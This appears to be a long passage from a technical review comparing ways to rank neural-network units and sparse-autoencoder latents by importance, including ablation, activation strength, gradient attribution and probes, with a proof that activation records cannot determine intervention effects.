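| Latents removed | Error along PC1 | Sideways error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 50 | 187 | 193 |
| Both | 100 | 0 | 100 |

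Removing one latent leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which nearly doubles the error compared with removing both. The later layers receive a large false signal in directions that normally carry information about the text, and the model's predictions get worse.

To test whether this happens in real SAEs, Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose ablation did the most damage and removed only the part of each one's contribution orthogonal to PC1, leaving the PC1 signal intact. This reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole latent in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

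The same geometry explains why these latents don't recur when the SAE is retrained. Many angles and sideways directions give a perfect reconstruction of PC1. The main experiments use TopK SAEs, which limit how many latents can be active but not how large their activations can be, so training doesn't favor any one solution. Each run's random starting point determines which solution it reaches.

Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs per model and counted latents from different runs as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 latents by ablation damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Across the five worst-affected models, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no match. Only about 1% of latents divide PC1 among themselves, but they are concentrated at the top of the ranking. Ablating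 them does cause damage, but that damage depends on how a particular SAE divided PC1, so it isn't good evidence about which concepts the language model uses.

The share of total variance explained, the usual measure of SAE quality, can be high even when an SAE misses much of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1). In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

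Delisle and Tan tested three repairs:

- Subtract the PC1 component from the activations before training the SAE, and add it back to the SAE's output afterwards. In affected models, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%.
- Keep the existing SAE, but leave out of the ranking any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excludes less than 4% of latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred.
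- Penalize large activations during training. In the example above, a single latent along PC1 needs an activation of 100, while the pair needs 386 in total, so the penalty favors the single latent. In GPT-2, the share that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

The problem depends on the model and the type of SAE. Two Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant, had recurrence rates of 87% and 92% without repair. ReLU SAEs, whose standard training penalizes activation size, had rates of at least 95% in every model.

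Switching to a different ranking method doesn't reliably solve the problem. In GPT-2, only 4% of the top 50 latents recurred under mean ablation, 12.5% under gradient times activation and 7% under integrated gradients. Resampling helped when it left zeros unchanged and replaced each active value with another of the latent's active values. With this method, 83% recurred in GPT-2, but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

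A ranking can recur and still be wrong, so Delisle and Tan also tested whether patching the top latents could control the model's answer. They chose five from each top 50 and patched them to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they excluded the latents aligned with PC1, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B it worked about 64% of the time with or without the exclusion. Excluding those latents clearly improved the rankings in the three affected models, but in two of them patching still seldom switched the answer.

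### Unnatural states

Delisle and Tan's result illustrates a general objection to ablation. An intervention can put the model into a state that no real input would produce. Performance may then collapse because later layers receive activations unlike any that occurred in training, even if the unit did nothing relevant to the task.

Interventionists usually reply that a researcher can choose more natural replacements. Mean ablation avoids the −5 in the earlier example, and patching uses only values that the unit takes on real inputs. This helps, but a combination of values can be abnormal even when each value is normal. If a researcher patches one head's output from a prompt about the Louvre into a run on a prompt about the Colosseum, the model is also in a state that it would never reach by itself.

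Partial interventions can do more damage than complete ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with outputs from a different prompt, and this lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads known to be involved in the task lowered it by about 4.7. The other heads apparently pushed the output away from the right answer.

Another reply is to compare each ablation with a control. If the damage comes mainly from disturbing the model, ablating random units of the same kind should do about as much damage. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes this comparison for sets of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. For most of its six tasks, ablating the selected sets did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size.

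It then applies a harder test by ablating the sets selected for other tasks. Ablating a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's set when the components were selected with integrated gradients, and by 5.4 points more when they were selected with RelP. The model needs these components for many tasks, so they are not specific to the task in question. Sets of single neurons were much more specific. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions, so they aren't explained by the choice to replace activations with zero.

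### The cost of testing every unit

Ablating 34 million latents one at a time is too slow, so the standard approach is to skip silent latents and use attribution to pick the most promising of the rest. This shortlist leaves out the redundant units and dormant backups that attribution fails to detect.

Joint ablation would find backup units, but there are too many combinations to test. A dictionary of 34 million latents contains about 580 trillion pairs. Even the 300 or so latents active on one token form about 45,000 pairs, and redundancy may involve larger groups. Gong and colleagues' method needs only two runs per candidate plus two shared runs, as long as the researcher already knows which main units to remove. They also found that comparing AtP\* scores before and after the removal identified the backups almost as well as ablating every candidate. Gradients may therefore find backups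 with little compute, if the researcher removes the right units first.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build the requirement into training. They split the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters) into many simple parts. A part should count as unneeded on a given input only if fully or partly removing it, along with any combination of other unneeded parts, preserves the model's output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the training procedure searches for those that change the output most.

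For min(1, a + b), this rule would prevent a researcher from dismissing both units, because removing both lowers the output by 1. The researcher could still describe either unit as needed and the other as unneeded. Joint ablation can show that the output depends on the pair, but it can't identify one of two interchangeable units as responsible.

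## How far the rankings disagree on the same network

Researchers can test how much the choice of ranking matters by scoring the same units in several ways, ablating them one at a time, and checking which scores best predict the damage. Ablation is an imperfect measure of importance because it can miss redundant units.

### Feature maps in a bird classifier

Molchanov and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2016. They further trained VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, on photos of 200 bird species. They then removed each of its 4,224 feature maps, one at a time, and recorded the absolute change in training loss.

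The table shows the rank correlation between this change and five scores that take less compute. The first column of figures is the average of the correlations within each of the 13 layers. The second is the correlation when all the maps are ranked together. The third is the same, but with each score first divided by the overall size of the scores in its layer.

| Score | Within layers | All layers, raw | All layers, rescaled |
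|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the map's weights | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Mutual information with the class | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Frequency (from the share of zeros) | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Taylor score (gradient times activation) | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Mean activation predicted the damage from removing a map fairly well, and better than frequency or mutual information did. The Taylor score did best within layers but worst when Molchanov and colleagues ranked all the maps together without rescaling. A likely reason is that their score averages over a map's positions, when it should sum over them because removing a map affects every position. Four pooling steps, each halving a map's height and width, separate the first layer from the last, so a first-layer map has 256 times as many positions as a last-layer map. Averaging therefore makes its score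 256 times too small relative to the last-layer map's. Maps within a layer are all the same size, so averaging doesn't change their ranking.

The gap between the two best scores depended on the layer. In the first layer, the Taylor score's correlation with damage was 0.95, compared with 0.65 for mean activation. In the last layer both correlations were 0.77, perhaps because the maps there have similar downstream sensitivities.

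The gap also depended on the network. In three other cases where Molchanov and colleagues retrained a network to recognize birds or flowers, the within-layer correlation was 0.51–0.65 for mean activation and 0.60–0.81 for the Taylor score. In AlexNet trained on ImageNet, it was only 0.09 for mean activation and 0.58 for the Taylor score, and the size of the weights did about as well as the Taylor score. Retraining may explain the difference. A network trained on a thousand kinds of object and then retrained on birds alone probably has many maps that seldom fire and no longer matter, and activation can identify those. A network still used for its original task should have fewer of them.

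In an appendix, Molchanov and colleagues compared the Taylor score with its two factors, activation and gradient. Across all maps in the bird classifier, the score rose roughly in line with both. Among the lowest-scoring 10% of maps, it followed activation much more closely. This is consistent with the idea that low activation is better evidence that a unit is unimportant than high activation is that a unit is important. The evidence is indirect, though, because the Taylor score is only an estimate of damage and already includes activation as a factor. Adding mean activation to the Taylor score hardly improved its correlation with measured damage.

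Their 2019 paper tested larger networks trained on ImageNet. It includes a score similar to activation magnitude, though it doesn't rank maps by activation itself. The score is the scale that batch normalization learns for each map, which sets how widely the map's activations vary. Within layers, this scale had a rank correlation of 0.41–0.47 with measured importance in three networks, compared with 0.85–0.97 for a revised Taylor score.

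The revised score depends heavily on where researchers measure the gradient. In a smaller network, Molchanov and colleagues found that the score's correlation with measured importance in one group of layers was 0.955 when they took the gradient just after batch normalization and 0.275 when they took it just before. Batch normalization largely undoes a small change in a map's scale, so the gradient before it is probably close to zero even for maps that the network needs. This is a form of the saturation problem, and it shows that attribution can perform poorly because it was applied at the wrong point in the network.

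### Two prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues compared rankings of SAE latents on two prompts, using their dictionary of about one million latents. They ablated every latent active on each prompt, so they didn't need attribution to choose candidates.

On the prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played, the five latents with the largest ablation effects responded to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. These cover the steps a person might take to reach the answer, "Sacramento". The top five by attribution were the same latents in a different order.

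The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation, the California latent 97th, and a latent for Los Angeles area codes 162nd, so a researcher reading down that list would have taken much longer to find them. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the top ten by attribution.

The two top tens shared three latents, which is more than chance would predict. At least 162 latents were active on the prompt, so two unrelated top tens would share at most 0.6 latents on average. Activation strength carried some information about which latents mattered, but the top ten by activation missed most of the important ones.

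The rankings agreed better on the other prompt, which reads:

John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels

Templeton and colleagues measured the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". Attribution and ablation both ranked a latent for people wanting to be alone first and a latent for sadness second. Several of the latents with the highest average activation respond to the start-of-sequence token, where massive activations occur. After Templeton and colleagues excluded these, the latent for wanting to be alone again ranked first, but the next two were less useful. One responds to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and the other to the word "alone". The sadness latent is active on "John feels", at the end of the prompt, so averaging over all the tokens may have lowered its rank.

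Pooling the latents from both prompts, Templeton and colleagues report a correlation with ablation effects of about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation.

Templeton and colleagues call the Kobe Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared "Sacramento" with other alternatives, attribution and ablation sometimes gave high scores to latents for trivia questions or for geography in general. They suspect that these latents make the model more likely to name a city at all, rather than, for example, repeat the question. On some other prompts, the important latents mostly reflected the wording of the input or the upcoming output. The intermediate steps may have happened in layers before or after the one they studied.

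These caveats are mainly about whether the important latents form a readable chain of reasoning. Attribution could predict ablation well even on prompts where they don't. But two prompts, at least one of them chosen because it worked well, aren't enough to estimate how large the gap between attribution and activation usually is.

### Reading-comprehension questions

The reading-comprehension experiment used many more prompts. Its questions come from SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase from a short passage. The table shows how many answers stayed exactly right when Shu and colleagues zeroed the top latents at every token in layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B Instruct.

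| Latents zeroed | Still correct, chosen by activation | Still correct, chosen by gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Zeroing the single latent with the highest gradient score did more damage than zeroing the 20 most active latents. The size of the edits can't explain this. The most active latents have, by definition, the largest average activations, so zeroing them removes more total activation than zeroing the same number chosen by gradient.

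The gap was even wider in later layers. Shu and colleagues zeroed about half as many latents as were active on the last token. In layer 20, 73.8% of answers stayed correct when they chose the latents by activation, but only 9.1% did when they used the gradient score. In layer 31, the figures were 69.5% and 6.5%. The gap was smaller in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where removing ten latents left 80.0% of answers correct when they were chosen by activation and 58.1% when they were chosen by gradient score.

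The activation ranking mostly reflected the passage, not the question. For two questions about the same passage, the sets of about 51 most active latents overlapped by 90%, while the sets chosen by gradient overlapped by only 50%. This makes sense because the activation score averages over every token, and the passage is about twelve times as long as the question. A latent that helps the model find the answer to one question may be active on only a few tokens.

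For the same question, the two methods' top sets shared only 18% of their latents, about nine out of 51. The bottom sets shared almost none, yet zeroing either set did very little harm. Most of the candidates apparently have little effect on the answer, so finding the few that matter is much harder than finding ones that don't.

### The advantage that attribution starts with

Attribution has a built-in advantage in all these tests. With a zero baseline, it is a first-order estimate of the effect of the same ablation the researcher performs, on the same prompt and for the same output. The activation ranking doesn't depend on which output the researcher measures. A close match between attribution and ablation shows that the estimate is accurate, but it isn't independent evidence that either method has found the units responsible for a concept.

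As with Dhamdhere and colleagues' test on ImageNet photos, this advantage is legitimate if the aim is only to predict ablations with little compute. But before choosing a question, someone looking for latents that matter for a topic needs a ranking that works on outputs that weren't used to compute it, and these tests don't measure that.

Attribution and ablating one unit at a time can both miss units that can replace each other, so a high correlation between the two methods can make attribution look more trustworthy than it is.

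Another of Shu and colleagues' experiments is less circular. They zeroed the top latents for one question, inserted the top latents and their activations from a different question about the same passage, and checked whether the model gave the second question's answer. This rarely worked, though it worked more often when they chose latents by gradient (8.0% of the time with ten latents, 4.6% with one) than by activation (4.6% and 4.2%). Switching the model to a specific new answer is much harder than breaking the old one, so we can't attribute all of the narrower gap to the fairer test.

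*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) computes gradient-based scores from three different outputs: the log probability of the model's top prediction, the log probability of the token that actually came next in the text, and the margin between the model's top two predictions. In causal tests of the resulting groups of neurons, every gradient-based score did better than all three scores based on activation alone. One of those activation scores multiplied the activation by the length of the neuron's output vector, so differences in that length don't explain the gap. Attribution therefore seems to beat activation even when it doesn't use exactly the right output, although these three outputs are closely related.

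Attribution can fail even when it uses the right output. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) used integrated gradients to look for neurons that store facts. Suppressing the neurons it found lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen by a baseline that ranks them by activation. But when *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the method in a small test, using one layer and 20 prompts, zeroing the top 20 neurons had the opposite of the expected effect, raising the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Eight of the neurons recurred on at least 16 of the 20 prompts, which would be odd if each fact had its own neurons. *Darkness Visible* concludes that these eight push the model towards common function words and don't store facts.

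In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating the SAE latents ranked highest by gradient attribution changed the model's behavior in only 5.4% of cases. Ablating the latents whose directions best matched a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) changed it in 6.8%. Latents that ranked highly by both methods had more effect than the same number chosen by either ranking alone.

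### A fairer and larger test

A better comparison would draw hundreds of prompts at random, without first checking whether the important latents fit a simple explanation. Researchers would choose units on half of the prompts, ablate them on the other half, and measure at least one output not used to choose them. Guo and colleagues made held-out comparisons in four language models and found that gradient-based predictions matched the sign of real ablation effects far more often than probe-based ones.

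The test should also include a stronger version of the activation ranking, because averaging over a whole passage is a poor way to find latents relevant to one question. Researchers could leave out the first token, use only the positions where they plan to ablate, and subtract each latent's average activation on other questions about the same passage, which would remove much of what the questions share. If attribution still performed far better, this would be much better evidence that activations lack the necessary information, and not just that researchers have summarized them poorly.

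Comparing each edit with a control perturbation of the same size would help to separate units that activate strongly from units whose changes strongly affect the output. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey multiplied the activation of SAE latents in a four-layer transformer by 0 or 2 and measured the increase in the model's loss. He compared this with the increase from perturbations of the same size in other directions. Changing the latents generally increased the loss more than the controls did, so the effect seems to depend on the latents' directions as well as the size of the edit. A comparison of rankings could use the same controls for the top units on each list.

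Before comparing another ranking with an ablation ranking, researchers should check that the ablation ranking is reproducible. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ablated single neurons in a language model with about 250,000 neurons and measured how well the model predicted the text of its reasoning. The median effect was 0.000024, smaller than the effect of about 0.0001 from a sham perturbation the size of a rounding error. Neuron rankings computed separately on two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.059.

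By the standard formula for the effect of measurement noise, even a score that captured each neuron's true importance perfectly would have an expected correlation of only about √0.059, or 0.24, with the ablation ranking from one half of the data. A low correlation would therefore be weak evidence against the score.

Ablating larger groups produces effects big enough to measure, but adding up the effects of single ablations doesn't predict them. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum of the individual effects was negative every time, but the measured effect of removing the whole group was positive in 90% of cases. A larger test should therefore compare whole sets of units as well as single ones, as Shu and colleagues did.

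The choice of output measure can also change how good a score looks. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* tested one score, based on the alignment of each latent's direction, against several measures taken from the same ablations. The rank correlation was 0.33 for the change in the model's whole output distribution relative to the size of the edit, 0.23 for the absolute change in the probability of the original top token, and 0.02 for the signed change in that probability. The signed change mixes latents that raise the probability with latents that lower it, so a score that predicts only the size of an effect will look useless.

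A comparison can rank only the units it starts with. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Features that Make a Difference* that researchers usually train SAEs on activations alone, which biases the dictionaries against features with small activations but strong effects on the output. If a dictionary leaves out many such features, the remaining latents will make activation strength look like a better guide than it is. They propose using gradients when training the dictionary. It would be useful to run the same comparison on both kinds of dictionary.

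Ablation describes the network as it is now, and the result may not hold if training continues. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained about 37,000 models to test whether the loss immediately after pruning predicts performance after retraining. They found almost no relationship in networks the size of ResNet56 (a 56-layer image classifier) or larger. This is a serious problem for engineers who use ablation to decide which parts of a network to delete before retraining. It matters less to researchers explaining a finished model, but they would need to repeat their ablations after any further training.

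## Whether activation records can determine causal effects

Attribution usually predicted ablation better than activation did, but each comparison tried only a few activation scores. Guo and colleagues proved that a cleverer statistic or far more text can't, in general, make activation predict ablation as well as attribution does. Their proof shows that many response functions, which map the activations at one layer to the model's output, can fit the same record of natural activations and outputs but imply completely different effects for the same intervention.

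*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "estimand" for the exact quantity that would answer a researcher's question, such as the average change in refusal rate after an edit to some layer. An estimand is identifiable if the available evidence leaves only one possible value for it. Suppose a layer's activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. Editing them might change the refusal rate. But an earlier layer might instead drive both these activations and the refusal along separate paths, in which case the edit wouldn't change the refusal rate. The activation record looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't identify the edit's effect.

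### Different functions with the same record

The proof extends an example about a bank. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, imagine a loan model that scores applicants by gender, income and taxes paid:

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income + 0 × taxes

The bank now adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so the added term is zero for every real applicant and no score changes. But the weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on taxes, and an auditor who inspected the gradient would think that gender hardly mattered. Two models can therefore agree on all real data and have very different gradients.

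Guo and colleagues apply this to interventions inside a language model. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the data consist of two prompts that produce (1, 0) and (3, 0), with outputs 2 and 6. All three of these functions fit:

| Response function | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (3, 0) | Effect of adding 1 to the second activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 2x₁ + 5x₂ | 2 | 6 | +5 |
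| 2x₁ − 5x₂ | 2 | 6 | −5 |

No statistic can choose between them, because any statistic computed from these activations and outputs has the same value in all three rows.

The general construction works the same way:

1. Take the differences between all the activations that occur naturally. These give the directions in which the data vary.
2. Pick a direction v perpendicular to all of them.
3. Pick any natural activation x₁ and any number t, and replace the response function F(x) with F(x) + t v · (x − x₁).

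The added term is zero at every natural activation, so the record stays the same. But the effect of an intervention that moves the activations by c along v increases by tc. Since t can be any number, so can the effect, and the record doesn't determine even its sign. This holds for both the full effect of the intervention and its first-order estimate. The result applies to correlations, rank tests, probe coefficients and every other contrast score.

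The proof's two main assumptions are that the intervention, on average, pushes the activations at least partly in a direction in which the data don't vary, and that the altered functions count as possible explanations of the data. Requiring smoothness doesn't exclude these functions, because the added term is linear and contributes no curvature.

### What would escape the result

If natural activations varied in every direction, no direction v would be perpendicular to all the differences and the construction would fail, so more data could help in principle. Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, which gave groups of at most eleven. Eleven prompts can vary in at most ten directions, while the layers have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at every token. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside the directions in which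 the group varied. That figure mostly reflects the small groups, since almost any edit would lie outside ten directions in a space that large. It doesn't measure how much activations would vary with unlimited text.

Pooling prompts with different answers and lengths gives larger groups, but a probe fitted to the pooled data mostly distinguishes one answer or prompt length from another. The median share of a probe's coefficient that came from differences between the original groups was 63–82%, depending on the model.

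Even activations that vary in every direction are not enough to determine a unit's causal effect. The functions x and x³ have the same values at −1 and 1, but at both points the slope of x is 1 and the slope of x³ is 3. To learn the slope from data alone, a researcher would need natural activations very close to the ones in question, in every direction the intervention might take.

More precise measurements of the SAE don't determine causal effects either. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested SAEs against known features, and in one SAE every match between a decoder direction and a feature was correct. But a latent with the right direction might not activate when its feature is present, and a correct match doesn't show that changing the latent changes behavior as expected.

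A researcher who has the model's weights can compute its response function directly instead of guessing which function produced the activation record. One backward pass per prompt gives the function's slope in every direction, including directions in which natural activations never vary.

### Three errors of a linear probe

To see what goes wrong when a researcher relies on the record anyway, Guo and colleagues studied the simplest way to turn a correlation into a prediction. They fit a straight line to the output as a function of one latent's score, which is how far the activations at the final token extend along its decoder direction. The slope multiplied by the average edit is the predicted effect. The gap between this prediction and the attribution is exactly

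prediction − attribution = curvature error + omitted-variable error − covariance of edit and sensitivity

They give a small example of each. The last column here is the average change in output when a researcher performs the whole intervention.

| Source of error | Natural activations | Output | Intervention | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
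| Omitted variable | (x, x) | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

The curvature error arises because a probe measures the slope between natural activations, while attribution uses the slope at each activation. For example, if the output is x³ and the activations are −1 and 1, the line between the two points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both. The error disappears if the output is linear or the activations follow a normal distribution. SAE latents are usually zero and occasionally large, so their distribution is far from normal.

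The omitted-variable error occurs, for example, when two coordinates are equal on every prompt but the model's output depends only on the second. Three prompts might produce (1, 1), (2, 2) and (5, 5), with outputs 1, 2 and 5. A probe on the first coordinate fits perfectly, with a slope of 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to this coordinate will raise the output by 1. But changing (2, 2) to (3, 2) leaves the output at 2, so the true effect is 0.

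These two coordinates have the same activation strength, frequency, selectivity and correlation with everything else, so every ranking based on activations ranks them equally. More prompts wouldn't distinguish them if the coordinates were equal on every prompt, but one prompt that produced unequal values, such as (2, 3), would. The gradient also distinguishes them, since it is 0 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. In an SAE, this kind of error can arise when several latents share a concept. It also arises when a latent fires only early in the prompt and a probe reads only the final token, because the probe then predicts that ablating the latent will do nothing, whatever its real effect.

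The third error arises because the size of an ablation depends on the latent's activation, which varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a latent is inactive on nine prompts out of ten, and the output's sensitivity to it on those nine is −1. On the tenth prompt, its activation is 10 and the sensitivity is 2. The average activation is 1 and the average sensitivity is −0.7, so multiplying the averages gives an estimated effect of −0.7. The actual average effect is +2, because the latent raises the output by 20 on the tenth prompt and has no effect on the other nine. The difference of 2.7 between the actual and estimated effects is the covariance between activation and sensitivity.

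This matters for real SAEs because most latents fire rarely. Guo and colleagues split the attribution of each ablation into two parts, the product of the averages and the covariance. The covariance was the larger part for 52% of the latent-task pairs in GPT-2, 34% and 39% in two Gemma models, and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. It reversed the sign of the attribution for 26%, 17%, 18% and 4% of pairs, respectively. In those cases, even a researcher who knew both the latent's average activation and the average sensitivity to it would get the sign wrong.

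The last row of the table also shows that attribution isn't always more accurate than the probe. The probe correctly predicts an average change of −½, while attribution predicts −1 because the output is a curved function of the unit's activation. The probe succeeds because the unit's natural values include zero and nothing else affects the output. The ablation therefore moves the model from one natural state to another, and the record already contains the output for both. Zeroing a single latent in a language model seldom produces a natural state, because the other activations stay as they were.

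### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, adding and subtracting, and identifying who received the book from John. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others for most of the tests.

The study began with latents selected by FDFI, a feature-importance method that uses only recorded activations and outputs. The probe's coefficient was typically 22 to 36 times as large as the attribution, depending on the model. These ratios exaggerate the gap because the groups of prompts were small. If the two quantities had been equal, errors in estimating the coefficient would still have made it look 4 to 15 times as large as the attribution. The observed ratios are larger than that, so noise doesn't explain the whole gap.

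Single ablations were a harder test. For cases where zeroing a latent changed the output, the table shows how often each method predicted the direction of the change and how well the gradient's predictions correlated with the actual changes within a task.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with actual change, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 |
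| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 |

The probe's scores of 17–35% are worse than guessing, but a prediction of no change counted as a miss, and the probe predicted no change whenever the latent was inactive at the final token. The low scores therefore don't mean that its predictions usually pointed the wrong way. The gradient's figures are impressive on their own, though in the Gemma models the gradient predicted the direction of the change much better than the size.

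Averaging the probe's scores over every token of the prompt reduced the share of latent-task pairs for which it predicted no change from 9–53% to at most 2%. But its predictions were still typically 3 to 18 times as large as the attribution, and had the opposite sign in 16–54% of cases.

In the earlier example about Turkey, the gradient correctly predicted that zeroing the latent FDFI ranked first would change the answer's log probability far less than zeroing the one ranked 23rd. The predicted changes were 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations of that log probability, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201. The example isn't evidence that attribution is better than FDFI, because it had to come from a task on which attribution outperformed FDFI.

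Predictions for several latents together can fail even when those for single latents are good. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, Guo and colleagues zeroed ten latents chosen by attribution. The individual predictions summed to +0.316, but the actual change was −0.066.

### Choosing sets of latents

The evidence on whether attribution helps researchers choose better latents comes from comparing whole sets. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten latents, zeroed them together on held-out prompts, and measured the size of the average change in the answer's log probability.

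| Attribution compared with | Combinations where attribution's set had the larger effect | Average lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe coefficient | 28 of 28 | 1.06 |
| Correlation | 28 of 28 | 0.95 |
| Rank test | 28 of 28 | 0.93 |
| Difference of means | 24 of 28 | 0.72 |
| FDFI | 23 of 28 | 0.49 |

On Gemma-2-2B, though, FDFI's sets had the larger effect, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Attribution's overall lead over FDFI is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 1.44 once Guo and colleagues allowed for the choice of tasks. A sophisticated method that uses no gradients may therefore choose sets about as well as attribution does.

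The comparison also favors attribution because its sets are chosen to maximize the combined predicted effect, so their latents are all predicted to move the answer's probability in the same direction. The correlation, rank-test, difference-of-means and coefficient sets ignore sign, so they can mix latents that raise the probability with latents that lower it, whose effects partly cancel. Choosing latents of one sign under every method would show how much of attribution's lead comes from this difference.

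### When the intervention is large

Attribution is a local estimate, so it should fail for large enough interventions. Guo and colleagues steered the FDFI latents by adding and subtracting multiples of each latent's maximum activation. For changes equal to the maximum, attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of latent-task pairs, depending on the model. For changes five times as large, this rose to 65–74%. Attribution was still closer to the actual effect than the probe's coefficient was at least 95% of the time.

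Attribution also became less useful for ranking latents as the steering steps grew. In another set of 28 combinations of model and task, it gave the top rank to the latent with the largest response per unit of steering in all 28 for small steps, in 16 when steps equaled the maximum activation, and in 5 when they were five times that size. Random choice would be right in about 3.

Attribution is hard to rely on for steering because it was most accurate at the strengths that changed the model's output least. Steering at a latent's maximum activation changed the model's top answer in 5–22% of cases, and steering at five times the maximum changed it in 30–68%. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate latent at ten times its maximum. Anyone planning to steer that strongly should test the latents at that strength.

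Large interventions also make it harder to learn a unit's normal role. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that even swapping in natural values can produce an unnatural state. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, which includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the circle. They also tested three common intervention techniques on real networks, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

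When an intervention changes a unit's activation in an unnatural way, the unnatural part of the change may not affect later layers or the output. But it may also switch on a pathway that natural inputs never use. The output may then change as the researcher expected, but because of that pathway rather than the unit's usual role. An intervention can therefore provide causal evidence that activation records can't, and still be a poor guide to what the unit does on ordinary text.

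*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that infinitely many steering directions have equivalent effects on behavior, because the output is insensitive to many changes in the activations. So even if a direction makes a model more polite, the model may not represent politeness along that direction.

### What follows for activation strength

A unit's average or maximum activation contains less information than its correlation with the output, because it is computed without the output. The impossibility result therefore applies to activation strength too. In general, no threshold, rescaling or average of a unit's activations can determine what would happen if someone changed them. The exception is zeroing a silent unit, which has no effect under any response function.

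The result establishes that a network with the same activation record could respond differently. It doesn't establish that training tends to produce such networks, so it doesn't show that activation strength is a bad guide in practice. Evidence for that comes from ablations in trained models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma.

Adding activation to a ranking based on other measures can still improve it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, ablating the latents whose directions best matched a probe for truth seldom changed the model's true-or-false answer. Choosing 16 latents by both alignment and activation nearly tripled the rate of changed answers to 17.6%, almost matching the 18.1% from removing the probe's entire direction. The study also ranked latents by gradient sensitivity without multiplying it by activation, and this did no better than alignment alone.

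Researchers can also intervene on some latents to learn which statistics predict the effects of intervening on others. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 latents in each of four language models. Duan measured how consistent each latent's effect was across contexts and how much steering it disturbed other latents. A regression trained on some of the latents then predicted these side effects for the rest, using statistics such as how crowded a latent's decoder direction is and how strongly it points towards particular output tokens. Its predictions matched the measured side effects better than those of a regression on activation strength, with rank correlations 0.18 to 0.39 higher.

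This is consistent with the theorem, because the regression was fitted to real interventions and some of its inputs came from the models' weights. Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2, but in Llama-3.1-8B the strength of a latent's direct effect on the output tokens best predicted disturbance to other latents. A researcher with a new model would therefore have to intervene on some of its latents before knowing which statistics to trust.

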